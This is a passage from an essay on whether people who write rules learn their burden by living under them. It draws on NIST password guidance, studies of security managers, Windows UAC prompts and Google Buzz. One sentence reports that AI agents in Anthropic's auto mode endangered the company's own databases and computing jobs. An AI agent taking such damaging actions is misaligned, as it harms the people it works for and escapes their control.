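As an employee, Burr presumably had to follow the office password rules. But rewriting the guideline wouldn't have spared him any password changes, so he lacked the selfish motive that working under one's own rules is supposed to provide. The office rule was also far stricter than the guideline's examples, so a colleague tired of changing passwords every 90 days had more reason to blame the IT department than to blame Burr.

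NIST is a weaker test of self-application than it first appears. The first prediction is that friction should fall when authors work under their own rules and have the power to change them. Friction stayed high at NIST for years, but the guideline's authors probably didn't control the rules that caused it. Standards bodies and government departments often divide the work this way, so requiring authors to follow their own rules may not bind the people who could fix the rules causing the friction.

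### The correction

In June 2017, NIST rewrote the guideline to favour long, memorable phrases and advise against composition rules and routine password changes. That August, Burr, then 72 and retired, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Much of what I did I now regret." He said the rules drove people "bananas" and that people didn't pick good passwords whatever you did. According to The Week, he had looked for data when he wrote the appendix but found none, and was under pressure to finish quickly. Gizmodo reports that he relied mostly on a white paper from the 1980s.

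NIST turned the advice into a prohibition eight years later, in July 2025. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues' *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbids composition rules and routine password changes in the systems it covers. NIST has also dropped Burr's entropy estimates. Its current appendix on password strength says that entropy is hard to estimate for passwords people choose themselves, and relies mainly on length instead. It adds that phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password) works just as well on a complicated password as on a simple one.

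By 2025 the authors included a researcher who had studied how password rules affected users. Yee-Yin Choong of NIST had examined the password habits of federal employees on a much larger scale than the diary study. The authors also thank Burr for past contributions, along with Mary Theofanos, who helped run the diary study.

### Why it took so long

Burr's lack of data explains the original mistake, and probably much of the delay. NIST couldn't easily tell whether composition rules made passwords harder to guess until researchers had large numbers of real passwords to examine, many of them from security breaches. But by 2012 there was good evidence. Kelley (2012) compared several kinds of password rule and found that requiring only that passwords be long gave excellent protection against guessing. NIST published another edition of the guideline in August 2013, with Burr still the first author,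 but the rewrite came nearly four years later.

Evidence about the burden on users had been available for even longer. In 1999, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, who later worked on the diary study, published research on how badly standard password policies suited users. According to Bentham's Gaze, the research was requested by accountants at the British telecoms company BT, not by its security administrators, because the cost of helping people with password problems was tripling every year. This suggests that the burden was noticed because it cost the company money, even though the people who set the rules presumably had passwords too.

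A second explanation is that staff complaints didn't reach the authors. Several diary participants worried that the IT department would ban their coping methods if it found out. NIST's management supported the research and had no such plans, but people who fear losing a workaround have good reason not to complain about the rule that made it necessary.

But the researchers and the authors weren't far apart. Michelle Steves, the diary study's first author, worked in the same NIST laboratory as Burr's division. Britain offers a rough comparison. In 2015, two years before NIST's guidance came out, the British government published new password guidance based partly on research by an institute Sasse led. A closer link between researchers and authors may explain why Britain was two years earlier, but its guidance still came 16 years after Sasse's first study.

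The third explanation is that too many other organisations depended on the guideline. Sullivan, in *A sincere mea culpa in IT?*, points out that Burr never presented the rules as beyond question, but managers enforced them as if he had. Managers have a good excuse after a breach if they followed a national standard, and may get the blame if they dropped an unpopular rule, even a useless one. NIST couldn't remove those incentives, and it had reason to be careful about changing advice that so many people relied on. Its revisions were also slow. Morgan (2011), in *Password scheme design tool*, welcomed a "long-awaited" new edition that had grown from 54 pages to 109 and still contained the material on password entropy.

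Dependence on the standard probably best explains the years after 2012, since the evidence was available by then and some of the people who understood it worked at NIST. It also explains why many organisations kept the old rules after NIST changed its position in 2017. The lack of a channel for complaints seems less important, because complaints would only have confirmed what was already in the appendix about people's behaviour.

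### Exposure without measurement

The people who followed these rules every day learned that they were annoying, but couldn't learn whether they worked. A password's owner doesn't notice when a composition rule stops an attacker from guessing it, and may not notice when an attacker succeeds. One diary participant said nobody had ever broken into his account, then added, "that I know of". Even if the guideline had applied to Burr's own password, he could have spent ten years under it without learning whether the composition rule was worth 6 bits or 3.

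Even with experience, people didn't have an accurate idea of the friction. Before the diary day, many participants told the researchers they would log in far more than 20 times. Several logged in much less than they expected, and only a few had underestimated. The researchers suspect that people remember the worst occasions, such as the three hours one administrator spent looking for an old password while part of the network was down. An author who judged a rule by memory could make the same mistake and loosen a control because of one bad experience.

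The diaries corrected that impression of the friction, but they couldn't show which rules to drop. Steves and colleagues recommended a single login for all of an organisation's systems or, failing that, one password policy throughout. They thought a single policy would help even if it had the strictest composition rules and the shortest expiry time of any in use. It probably would have, since people would have had only one set of rules to remember. Somebody had to try guessing the passwords to discover that the composition rules themselves were a mistake.

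## What security managers know about the burden they impose

Burr wrote advice for strangers, but a company's security manager usually has to work under the rules they write. In a large company this person is often the chief information security officer (CISO), who decides how complicated passwords must be, how soon a screen locks and which programs people may install. If people learn how burdensome a rule is by working under it, CISOs should know how burdensome their own rules are.

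### The compliance budget

The burden of a security rule depends partly on how many other rules there are. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of complying against what they expected it to achieve. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls away. An organisation can therefore ask only a limited amount of effort from its employees, and should reserve it for the rules that matter most.

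Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee of a company will put up with 15 minutes of security work a day. The existing controls take 14 minutes. The CISO then adds a page that makes them justify each visit to an unfamiliar website.

| Control | Minutes a day | Incidents prevented a year | Can employees skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | 5 | 10 | No |
| Checking emails for fraud | 4 | 6 | Yes |
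| Sending files through an approved service | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Labelling documents by sensitivity | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| New: justifying website visits | 4 | 2 | No |

The total is now 18 minutes, so employees have to save three. The easiest way is to stop using the approved service and send files from their personal email. The new control prevents two incidents a year, but abandoning the file service allows four that it used to prevent. A CISO who knew the total could have dropped the labels and cut a minute from logging in, perhaps by letting people stay logged in for longer. If the longer sessions did no harm, the company would have had one fewer incident a year than before the new control.

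The CISO wouldn't have discovered the problem by trying out the new control. They would have found that it took four minutes a day, which is bearable, and carried on using the file service. CISOs probably also have larger budgets than their colleagues. They are more likely to believe that a control works, and security is part of their job, whereas an accountant who spends time on it has less time for the accounts.

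The compliance budget is a metaphor more than a measurement. Seventeen interviews can show that people's patience runs out, but not how many minutes that takes or whether it happens suddenly. Beautement and colleagues also thought organisations could influence where employees perceive the limit to be.

### Thirty security chiefs in Switzerland

For *Employees Who Don’t Accept the Time Security Takes Are Not Aware Enough*, Hielscher, Menges and colleagues (2023) held five half-day workshops with 30 security leaders between November 2021 and July 2022. Most of the leaders were chief information security officers, and their organisations had between 220 and 100,000 employees. The researchers presented findings on how security rules interfere with people's work and discussed the subject with the group.

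The researchers asked whether the CISOs knew how much time their employees spent each day on tasks such as logging in. The answers ranged from zero to 15 minutes. Most admitted they had never thought about how much friction logging in could cause, and some disliked the question. One said that an employee who doesn't accept the time it takes "is not aware enough" and needs more awareness training. On that view, no complaint counts against a rule, and each one leads to more training, which takes up more of the employee's time.

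At the median organisation in the group, which has 4,500 employees, the difference between zero and 15 minutes per employee is 1,125 hours a day, or the working day of about 140 people. Still, the guesses weren't absurd, since the diaries kept by NIST's staff imply that work logins take a little under five minutes a day. Most of the CISOs had never considered the matter, which is more telling because they presumably had to log in to systems themselves. Hielscher and colleagues don't report how long the CISOs' own logins took or whether any CISOs had exemptions. Some may have experienced the delays and thought nothing of them, and others may have arranged to avoid most of them.

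The CISOs did measure, or wanted to measure, how many employees clicked on phishing emails. Many ran simulations, in which a company sends its own staff a fake phishing email and counts how many fall for it. One CISO said that asking superiors for employees' time got nowhere, but that showing them the phishing numbers worked. When the researchers presented evidence that the simulations don't make people better at detecting phishing, the CISOs still defended the simulations because they had no other figures to show the board. A CISO who schedules a simulation can also hardly experience it as employees do, because the CISO knows it's coming and doesn't have to wonder whether an invoice is part of the test.

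Some of the CISOs thought people above them didn't have to follow the rules. One said the problem was "the tolerance for non-compliance at the top", but that this tolerance was probably falling. The remark could mean that executives ignore the rules themselves or that they let others do so. Another CISO, discussing banned software, wanted everyone to follow the same rules, "including the CEO". A CISO who exempts executives avoids an argument but leaves powerful people with less reason to press for a better rule, as with the ChatGPT exception at CISA.

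The CISOs were volunteers: the organisers sent 92 invitations, and the 30 people who came all had some interest in how security affects employees. They probably think about friction more than other CISOs do, so the study may overstate how often the profession considers it. But one of the researchers was lecturing them on what was wrong with their methods, which may have made them defensive. The researchers typed notes instead of recording the sessions and couldn't always tell who had made a remark. All the participants worked in Switzerland. The most striking quotations therefore show that some CISOs hold these views, but can't be used to estimate how many do.

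### Managers who know and can't act

Another study from the same research group gives a more favourable picture of security managers. For *Lacking the Tools and Support to Fix Friction*, Hielscher, Schöps and colleagues interviewed 14 CISOs and security consultants with an average of 20 years' experience. The interviewees knew that friction was a serious problem, and said that it often reduced productivity and made their organisations more vulnerable. They could identify its causes but couldn't remove them, because their organisations put compliance with external standards first.

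The two studies came out in the same year and seem to contradict each other. The difference may come partly from the participants, since a consultant sees the same rule fail at many companies, and partly from the method. Somebody who has agreed to an interview about friction is likely to say it matters, whereas a CISO surrounded by other CISOs may be more inclined to defend the profession. Neither study shows that the managers learned about friction by working under their own rules.

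The interviews explain how a rule can stay burdensome even when the person who wrote it feels the burden. A CISO may hate changing passwords as much as anyone, but if the auditor expects them to expire every 90 days, dropping the rule could mean failing the audit. The Swiss CISOs were similarly constrained, since they could rarely make training compulsory or get managers to set aside time for it, and vendors decided how the security products they bought were designed.

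For this reason, Hielscher, Schöps and colleagues mostly suggest remedies that don't rely on managers experiencing the burden themselves, such as writing usability into regulations and standards, giving managers performance targets for usable security, training them in it, and making it part of daily processes. Changing the standards looks the most promising, because it would turn the managers' main obstacle into a reason to act. NIST's ban on routine password changes does this for the systems it covers.

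Security managers may also lack a way to turn what they know into a decision. *A Stealth Approach to Usable Security* (Parkin, van Moorsel and colleagues, 2010) argued that CISOs didn't know how to apply usability research to a choice about a particular rule, even if they knew and cared about the burden on employees. A CISO has to justify that choice to senior managers, who want to hear about money and business risk, so employees' annoyance is a weak argument.

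Parkin and colleagues therefore designed a tool to show how a policy would affect productivity and people's willingness to comply, as well as risk. They took paper mock-ups to three security managers, two with long experience in finance and one at a British university, and worked through examples such as a change to the password rules. One described the job as making it as easy as possible for the business to do its work. But the researchers only consulted the managers about a prototype, so the study doesn't show whether such a tool would lead anyone to write better rules.

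CISOs could also learn about friction from employees if the two groups talked more. *The information security digital divide between information security managers and users* (Albrechtsen and Hovden, 2009) drew on surveys and in-depth interviews with both groups in Norway. Managers mostly saw users as a threat, while users saw themselves as an unused resource. Because the groups had little contact, managers tended to rely on unrealistic assumptions about the working day and chose methods that didn't fit it.

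*Security dialogues* (2016) reports, from six interviews at one organisation, that poor interactions between security staff and other employees had left neither side trusting the other, and that some employees ignored security or actively avoided it. An employee who avoids the security team won't tell it which rules don't work. The managers in these studies presumably had to log in and lock their screens too, but evidently couldn't work out from that what other people's working days were like.

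### Why the same rule costs an expert less

One reason is that security experts handle security differently from non-experts. In *no one can hack my mind*, Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015) surveyed 231 people with at least five years' experience in computer security and 294 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about what they did to stay safe online. Experts most often mentioned installing updates (35%, against 2% of non-experts), while non-experts most often mentioned antivirus software (42%, against 7% of experts). About a fifth of the non-experts said they changed their passwords frequently, compared with 2% of the experts.

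Others have since repeated the survey twice. Busse, Schäfer and Smith (*Replication*, 2019) found the gap just as wide among 75 mostly European experts and 288 non-experts. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (*Replication*, 2025) surveyed 75 experts and 990 non-experts and found it had narrowed in some respects. More non-experts now used two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Many still didn't use a password manager, a program that creates and remembers passwords.

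| | Experts, 2015 | Non-experts, 2015 | Experts, 2025 | Non-experts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use no password manager | 27% | 76% | 9% | 44% |
| Use two-factor authentication on at least one account | 89% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| Use antivirus software | 63% | 85% | 33% | 73% |
| Have system updates install automatically | 39% | 29% | 32% | 39% |

Password managers show how these habits could mislead someone who writes rules. Suppose a CISO requires every password to have 16 characters, including a symbol, and to change every 90 days. If the CISO uses a password manager, each change takes a few clicks. A colleague without one has to invent and memorize a new password each time, and may have to call the helpdesk after forgetting it. Both follow the same rule, but the CISO could follow it for ten years without finding out how much work it makes for the colleague.

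The experts recommend password managers, but using one was the only advice in the 2025 survey that experts rated as good and non-experts didn't rate as realistic. One expert conceded that a password manager works well once set up correctly, but sometimes fails on a phone for no apparent reason. People who can usually fix such a fault will remember it as a minor nuisance, while others may give up on the program.

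Skill also lets experts ignore their own advice. In 2015, 38% of the experts said they often clicked on links from people they didn't know, compared with 12% of the non-experts. One expert, who had recommended never opening emails from strangers, admitted to doing it "all the time" and added, "but I tell my mother not to." A few said they could tell when it was safe. They may be right, though Ion and colleagues cite a study of a large company in which people with technical job titles encountered more malware than people with less technical ones.

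Ten years later, Ortloff and colleagues found the same pattern. 80% of experts thought it good advice not to open attachments from unknown senders, but only 11% followed it, compared with 56% of non-experts. Some of this gap may come from the wording, because the 2015 questionnaire asked people whether they opened emails from strangers, not attachments. The experts also rated automatic updates highest, but were slightly less likely than non-experts to use them. Some preferred to wait until they knew an update was stable.

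These experts were in effect granting themselves exemptions. Unlike an executive who gets a waiver, they didn't need anyone's permission, and they could reasonably argue that the advice was for people with less skill. But an expert who opens attachments from strangers never finds out how hard it is to do without them, especially for someone like a recruiter, whose job is largely opening CVs from strangers.

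The recruiter's problem comes more from the job than from a lack of skill, so even a scrupulous CISO would learn little about it by following the same rules. One of the Swiss CISOs complained about software developers who wanted administrator rights so that they could install their tools, and said, "That must be forbidden!" There may be good security reasons for the ban, but a CISO who spends the day on budgets, risk reports and board presentations can live under it without ever needing a new tool.

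The surveys are only indirect evidence about CISOs. They cover what people say they do, mostly on their personal accounts, and the experts included students, engineers and researchers as well as some CISOs. The 2025 survey required only a year's experience of its experts, and more of them came from universities, so changes in the experts' figures may reflect who answered. In *Expert Password Management*, Stobert and Biddle interviewed security researchers and practitioners and found that they took more care with important accounts but treated the rest much as non-experts do. A CISO with a dozen unimportant work accounts might therefore find a strict password rule for all of them as tiresome as anyone else would. By following their own rules, rule-makers probably learn the most about burdens like this one, which fall on everyone and which skill does little to reduce.

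### Involving the employees

For a doctoral thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Eirik Albrechtsen (2008) studied the measures that organisations use to influence employees' security behaviour. The most common was to write down what employees must do, which had little effect by itself, although other measures built on it. Albrechtsen found that involving employees directly, which also connects managers with the working day, was the most effective measure, but organisations made only modest use of it.

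The thesis includes an intervention study in which employees participated directly by discussing security and reflecting on it as a group. Their awareness and behaviour improved significantly, which is better evidence that participation works than a manager's opinion. Albrechtsen argues that participation would probably also make security measures easier to use and teach security staff how other people work. That is plausible, and it is the benefit that matters most for comparing participation with self-application, but the study measured only the employees, so it doesn't show that the rules or the managers changed.

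A manager could learn some of the same things by asking employees. Hielscher, Friedauer and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, surveyed employees at a site of a German car-parts supplier with 700 staff and received 182 usable responses. They asked which rules got in the way of people's work and why, whether the rules took too much time or concentration, and whether employees had ever kept an idea to themselves because they assumed security wouldn't allow it. No author could discover other people's unspoken ideas by working under the rules.

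Employees complained most about logging in, which the Swiss CISOs might have learned from a similar survey. The employees criticised the rules more openly than the researchers had expected. The researchers think this was because they were independent and because the works council, which represents employees, distributed the survey. They had no comparison group, so this is a guess, though some of NIST's diarists were wary of the IT department hearing about their workarounds. A CISO who sent out the same questions might get less critical answers. People with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, so the survey is more useful for identifying bad rules than for estimating how many people they bother.

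Somebody also has to be able to act on the answers. Hielscher and Parkin (2024), in *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team*, interviewed 15 full-time security awareness managers at large European organisations. These managers had few ways to help employees who wanted to follow the training but couldn't. Hielscher and Parkin suggest that the managers become advocates for employees and press for more usable security. That change would require funding as well as a new job description. *From Compliance to Impact* (2023) describes a team at one agency that spent three years moving from enforcing compliance to helping employees make good decisions. Its budget just covered two contractors, and the agency's CISO doubted that it could do much more.

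Several of the Swiss CISOs thought their organisations were too big for this sort of contact, and one said that nobody could manage feedback from 14,000 employees. That is a good reason not to meet every employee, but a CISO could survey a random sample instead. If 200 randomly chosen employees answer, the result will usually be within about seven percentage points of what a survey of the whole workforce would find, and this margin is nearly the same for 14,000 employees as for 1,400. At ten minutes each, the answers would take about 33 hours of working time. If all 14,000 employees spend five minutes a day logging in, logins take about 1,170 hours a day.

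## Companies that test products on their own staff

Software companies that use their own products, a practice called dogfooding, can find many of a product's annoyances without a survey. Microsoft popularised the practice in the late 1980s, when Paul Maritz ran LAN Manager, a networking product that had no customers and a strong rival in Novell. According to GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food*, Maritz emailed the team that if they had no users, they would have to use it themselves. Brian Valentine, an engineering leader, set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the name remained in use.

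Microsoft (2011) explains that its staff came to use "dogfooding" for relying on any unreleased software for real work, though purists apply the word only to a team that uses its own product. The Windows team, for example, ran unreleased versions of Exchange Server, the company's email system, on unreleased versions of Windows. If the two didn't work together, the whole Windows division could be without email while somebody looked for the cause.

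### Daily builds of Windows NT

The best-known case is Windows NT, an operating system that a team under Dave Cutler began writing from scratch in the late 1980s. Every day the team combined its latest code into a new version, called a build. Steven Sinofsky, who later ran Windows development, recalls in Hardcore Software (*012. I Shipped, Therefore I Am*) that each build was reliable enough for the team to run on their own machines. By March 1991 the computers that assembled the builds also ran NT, according to *Programming Windows*.

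Dogfooding suited NT's faults. An unfinished operating system fails often, and a crash is hard to miss. A developer who introduced a fault one day would probably run into it the next, or hear about it from an annoyed colleague. Because each build added only a day's changes, the cause was fairly easy to find, and the person who could fix it was usually on the team. Developers also had a strong incentive to be careful, because Cutler moved into the build lab and anyone whose code had broken the build had to explain themselves to him. Microsoft's *It's on the whiteboard* recalls that this worked far better than making them wear a silly costume.

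A team also finds faults that one person would rarely encounter. For example, if a fault crashed a computer once in every 1,000 hours of use, a developer working eight hours a day would wait about six months to see it, on average, while a team of 200 would see it once or twice a day. But the same 200 developers could run the build for years without noticing a fault that let an attacker read other people's files, because none of them would be attacking the build.

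The evidence that dogfooding improves software is mostly anecdotal. Coding Horror, a programming blog, offers typical praise when it cites Windows NT to argue that dogfooding "keeps you honest". Nobody knows how NT would have turned out if its developers had used another system for their work, and the project had other advantages, such as a manager whom people were afraid to disappoint. It also missed its 18-month schedule by three years, according to slides on its history reproduced in *Microsoft culture*.

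Better evidence would come from comparing how many faults customers reported in similar products that staff had and had not used before release. No such study seems to exist, and people are more likely to tell stories about products that succeeded. ZDNet Australia's *Microsoft may restrict its workers' PC rights* reports that in 2006 Microsoft was still running early builds of its software on its own corporate systems. Its next Windows release was Vista, which many people regard as a failure.

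### User Account Control in Windows Vista

One reason people disliked Vista was User Account Control (UAC), which asked permission for administrative actions. On about 75% of Windows computers, the only account was an administrator's, with the right to change anything. Any program the owner ran, including malware, had the same right. Programmers had come to rely on this, so many ordinary programs didn't work without it.

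Vista gave administrators two sets of rights, one limited and one full, and ran their programs with the limited set. When a program needed to change the system, for instance to install software or turn off the firewall, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the administrator to approve. People with standard accounts, which had only limited rights, had to enter an administrator's password.

According to Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*, the main purpose of User Account Control prompts was to get more people to use standard accounts, rather than to protect them from malware. This would force software companies to write programs that didn't need full rights. The prompts inconvenienced users, but Microsoft was counting on that inconvenience to change how programmers at other companies wrote software.

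Microsoft's engineers knew before the launch that Vista asked users for approval too often. In June 2006, Steve Hiskey's *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1* called reducing prompts the User Account Control team's "Job #1". Testers were frustrated and the press coverage was bad. The trial version anonymously reported which programs were causing prompts, and the team examined these reports every week. Among the worst were a webcam program and the updater for Microsoft's own Messenger, which had asked for approval every time somebody logged in. The team fixed both, but Vista still had far too many prompts when it came out in January 2007.

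Microsoft's staff probably experienced a milder version of User Account Control (UAC) than many office workers did. Rothberg (2006), in *Microsoft Debates Reducing Employee Admin Rights*, reports that most of them had full administrator rights on their office computers, unusually for a company, so they could dismiss a Vista prompt with one click. Microsoft was meanwhile promoting standard accounts to other employers, whose staff would need someone else's password or might be refused. Microsoft's practice predated UAC, so it was not created to avoid the prompts, and the company's head of internal security was considering ending it. Even so, it meant that few employees could have learned what a standard account was like.

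### What the customer data showed

In October 2008 Ben Fathi's *User Account Control* set out what Microsoft had learned since Vista's launch. Fathi was the vice president in charge of the core of Windows. The figures compare the original Vista with Service Pack 1, its first major update. A session runs from login to logout, up to 24 hours.

| | Original Vista | After Service Pack 1 |
|---|---|---|
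| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

Prompts became less common partly because software companies had rewritten their programs, as Microsoft had hoped. But people install most of their software when a computer is new, so some of the decline would have happened anyway.

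Windows still caused about 40% of all prompts, and its share of the 50 biggest sources of prompts rose because other companies had fixed so many of theirs. This counts against the prediction that friction falls when people work under controls they wrote. Microsoft's engineers had worked with these prompts longer than anyone and had the power to change Windows, yet they apparently made slower progress than the outside companies they were trying to influence. The Windows prompts may have been harder to remove, since Fathi expected some to need deeper changes to the system. Engineers also couldn't always fix the prompts that annoyed them, because a prompt might come from another team's part of Windows or another company's program.

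Microsoft employees disagreed about whether the prompts had put pressure on the company. Fathi credited UAC with improving the engineering of Windows, because far fewer components now had full access to the system. Mark Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (July 2009) argues that prompts from Windows did nothing to educate or encourage Microsoft's engineers, and made users click through a message most of them didn't read. Both could be right if the decision to introduce UAC led to a clean-up but the daily annoyance afterwards didn't.

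Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. The approval rate is weak evidence of this, as it was with Claude Code. A lab study is stronger evidence, because only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Schneier on Security's *Ballmer Blames the Failure of Windows Vista on Security* (2009) blames the design of the warnings, which were almost always false alarms. Developers often use a warning to avoid making a decision themselves, even when the user knows less than they do.

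Nearly all of this evidence came from customers. Fathi lists anonymous usage data from people who had agreed to share it, a feedback panel, surveys, field tests, comments on blog posts and usability tests at Microsoft. He doesn't list employees' daily use of Vista, which may still have played some part, since a company explaining a redesign to its customers has reason to emphasise what they told it. But staff use couldn't have supplied the main findings, because an engineer who understood every prompt couldn't have known from that experience that most people didn't.

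### What Windows 7 gave up

In Windows 7, the next version, Microsoft reworded the prompts to make them clearer. In lab tests of the new designs, 83% of participants could explain why they had seen one. Microsoft also replaced Vista's choice between all prompts and none with four settings. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes the new default, under which Windows still showed a prompt when another company's program tried to change the system, but not when the user changed Windows settings.

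To make this possible, Windows gave many of its own programs full rights without requiring the user's approval. To qualify, a program had to carry Microsoft's digital signature for Windows code and be in a folder that people with limited rights couldn't alter. It usually also had to be marked as eligible. Microsoft left out the command prompt, for example, because it can run almost any instruction.

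Hiskey had rejected a similar idea in 2006. When users asked why they couldn't mark Windows components as trusted, he answered that malware with limited rights could then start a trusted component and use it to do damage, such as creating a new administrator account. In Windows 7, Microsoft chose the trusted components itself and excluded some of the riskiest, which addressed part of his objection.

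Microsoft compared the old and new settings before choosing the default. Jon DeVaan's *Update on UAC*, from February 2009, describes a test on an early build with two groups of "regular people", one with each setting. People became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in one session in 6.7 with the old setting and one in 24 with the new. At one session a day on 250 days a year, that is about 37 irritating days a year with the old setting and ten with the new.

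DeVaan also reports no meaningful difference in how many computers had malware. This is the right thing to measure, and no employee could have learned it from their own computer, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the groups. If each group had 500 people, 1% of computers normally became infected during the test, and the new setting doubled the risk, there might be five infections in one group and ten in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The test also counted only malware that Microsoft's own cleaning tool had found.

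Microsoft kept some of the prompts on purpose. Users had long wanted to exempt programs they used every day, but Russinovich explains that Microsoft refused because software companies might add their own programs to the list of exemptions during installation instead of fixing them. The number of programs and tasks causing prompts had already fallen by almost four-fifths, so the pressure on those companies seemed to be working. An employee tired of approving the same program every morning would have had good reason to want the list, but wouldn't have seen thousands of programmers elsewhere rewriting their code.

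### What the critics found

People who tried the public test version of Windows 7 soon found that changing the UAC level didn't cause a prompt, because the level was itself a Windows setting. A malicious program could therefore turn off all future prompts without the owner knowing. DeVaan replied that this wasn't a vulnerability, because the malware would already have to be on the computer. Commenters weren't persuaded, and one wrote that a guest could take a drink from the fridge without asking, but a host would want to know if the guest was removing the lock from the bedroom door.

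Microsoft agreed within hours to change UAC, Computerwoche's *Microsoft caves in, will change Windows 7 UAC* reports. Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* promised that changing the UAC level would require confirmation, much as changing a password requires the old one, and that the settings window would be better protected, a fix already under way. Microsoft's engineers therefore knew about at least part of the problem, but they are unlikely to have learned of it from ordinary use, because on an employee's computer the weakness would have looked like a welcome lack of prompts.

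Another weakness, which Russinovich concedes, was that malware could misuse the trusted Windows programs to get full rights without a prompt. He argues that the new default was no less secure than the old one, because malware could also trick people into approving a prompt, for example by swapping the file they thought they were installing. That is a reasonable argument about capable attackers, but a prompt still gives an attentive person a chance to refuse.

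Microsoft has since reconsidered, and Windows 11 now has a feature called administrator protection that stops programs from getting full rights silently. Microsoft explains that malware can exploit silent approval to install unwanted programs or change security settings. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, users must authorise every administrative action, as they did in Vista. Brink writes in *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* that the feature is only now reaching ordinary computers and is off by default. Most people will therefore keep a compromise much like the one in Windows 7 unless they or their employers turn the feature on.

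### Google Buzz and the contacts it published

Google's staff missed a more harmful problem when they tested Buzz, a social network that the company added to Gmail in February 2010. Buzz's default privacy setting made public the identities of the people each user emailed most.

Google offered Gmail users a choice between "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Google hadn't adequately told those who accepted that their frequent contacts would become public. Some of those who declined were enrolled in parts of Buzz anyway, and turning it off didn't remove people completely. Google received thousands of complaints. The exposed contacts included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors. Princeton CITP's *Google Buzzkill* (2010) quotes a warning that the Iranian or Chinese government could use Buzz to find out who political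 activists were talking to.

Google had tested Buzz on more than 20,000 employees. According to eWEEK's *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says*, the product manager, Todd Jackson, told the BBC that Google had skipped its Trusted Tester programme, in which employees' friends and relatives try products early. Bradley Horowitz, another Google manager, said he wouldn't have predicted the outcome. GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010) reports that Jackson also conceded that testing among employees hadn't been enough, and said Google was considering changing how it tested new features.

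Google had enough testers. If one person in 1,000 has a frequent contact whose exposure would do serious harm, a random sample of 20,000 people would contain about 20 of them, and the chance of it containing none is negligible. But Google's sample wasn't random, and several things could have hidden the harm.

If employees tested Buzz on their work accounts, their most frequent contacts were probably colleagues. Publishing those contacts revealed almost nothing, because anyone in the company could have guessed that an engineer emailed the rest of the team. For a psychotherapist, the same feature could reveal who was in treatment.

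Some employees must have had sensitive contacts too, especially on personal accounts. But reporting the problem could mean explaining it to colleagues. An employee secretly discussing a job with a rival would be unwise to complain to Google that Buzz had revealed it. That employee could quietly hide the list of contacts instead. Google's employees were better able than most people to find the setting, much as security experts can cope with rules that other people find too difficult. The FTC alleged that ordinary users found these controls confusing and hard to locate.

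UAC was different because interruptions annoy engineers and accountants in much the same way. Staff who test a product can find annoyances they share with customers, even if they underestimate how much others will tolerate. They can also find some kinds of harm. Anthropic's employees supplied useful incidents for auto mode because the agents were endangering the company's own databases and computing jobs. But Buzz could harm people through relationships that most of Google's staff didn't have at work, which supports the prediction that authors overlook harms they don't share.

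A quick repair, the usual remedy for a fault found in dogfooding, was also less useful here. When an NT developer fixed a crash, the next day's build worked properly and little was lost. Google's engineers worked around the clock and soon changed the defaults, but an abusive former partner who had already seen a user's list of contacts would still know the names on it.

### What the settlement required

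The case also involved a rule Google had written for itself. In its privacy policy, Google had promised to ask for consent before using people's information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. The FTC alleged that Google broke this promise by using Gmail data to build a social network. Employees in the internal test knew what it was for, so they were unlikely to notice that Google had not asked customers for consent.

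Google settled in March 2011 without admitting that it had broken the law. The settlement barred it from misrepresenting how it handled personal information. Google had to get people's consent before changing a product to share their data in a way that contradicted an earlier promise. It also had to submit to an independent audit of its privacy practices every two years for 20 years. Once the settlement was final, each violation could cost Google up to $16,000. The FTC finalised the settlement that October without adopting any of the changes the public had suggested, according to *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011) by EPIC, the privacy group that had filed the original complaint about Buzz.

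For the first time, the FTC also required a company to set up a comprehensive privacy programme. Goodwin's *FTC Settlement with Google Establishes New Norm for Privacy Enforcement* (2011) explains that Google had to put particular employees in charge, identify foreseeable risks, introduce controls against them and regularly check that the controls worked. Mondaq's *Proposed Settlement with Google Sets New Precedents* says the search for risks had to cover product design and research as well as staff training. Particular employees were therefore responsible for looking for harm, instead of Google relying on 20,000 employees to come across it.

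People who run such a programme can still fail to imagine lives unlike their own. Princeton CITP thought a more diverse group of testers would probably have spotted the problem. The friends and relatives in the Trusted Tester programme might have been enough, since more of them would have used Gmail for their private lives. Google could also have recruited a few dozen therapists, teachers, journalists and people going through a divorce, and privately shown each of them the list of contacts it was about to publish.

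## Legislators bound by their own laws

When Google broke its privacy promise, a regulator could hold the company to it. But legislatures write the laws that regulators enforce, so they can exempt themselves.

In *Federalist* 57, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed US constitution, James Madison answered critics who thought the House of Representatives would sacrifice the many to the few. He argued, among other things, that members could pass no law without its "full operation on themselves and their friends". He considered this one of the strongest bonds between rulers and the people, because it gave both the same interests.

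Madison stated as fact that members of the House would be bound by the laws they made, but no clause in the Constitution guaranteed it. He asked what would stop members from favouring themselves, and relied above all on the vigilance of the American people. A law can also apply to legislators without affecting them. Rules on commercial fishing permits, for example, apply to every member of Congress but affect only those who fish for a living.

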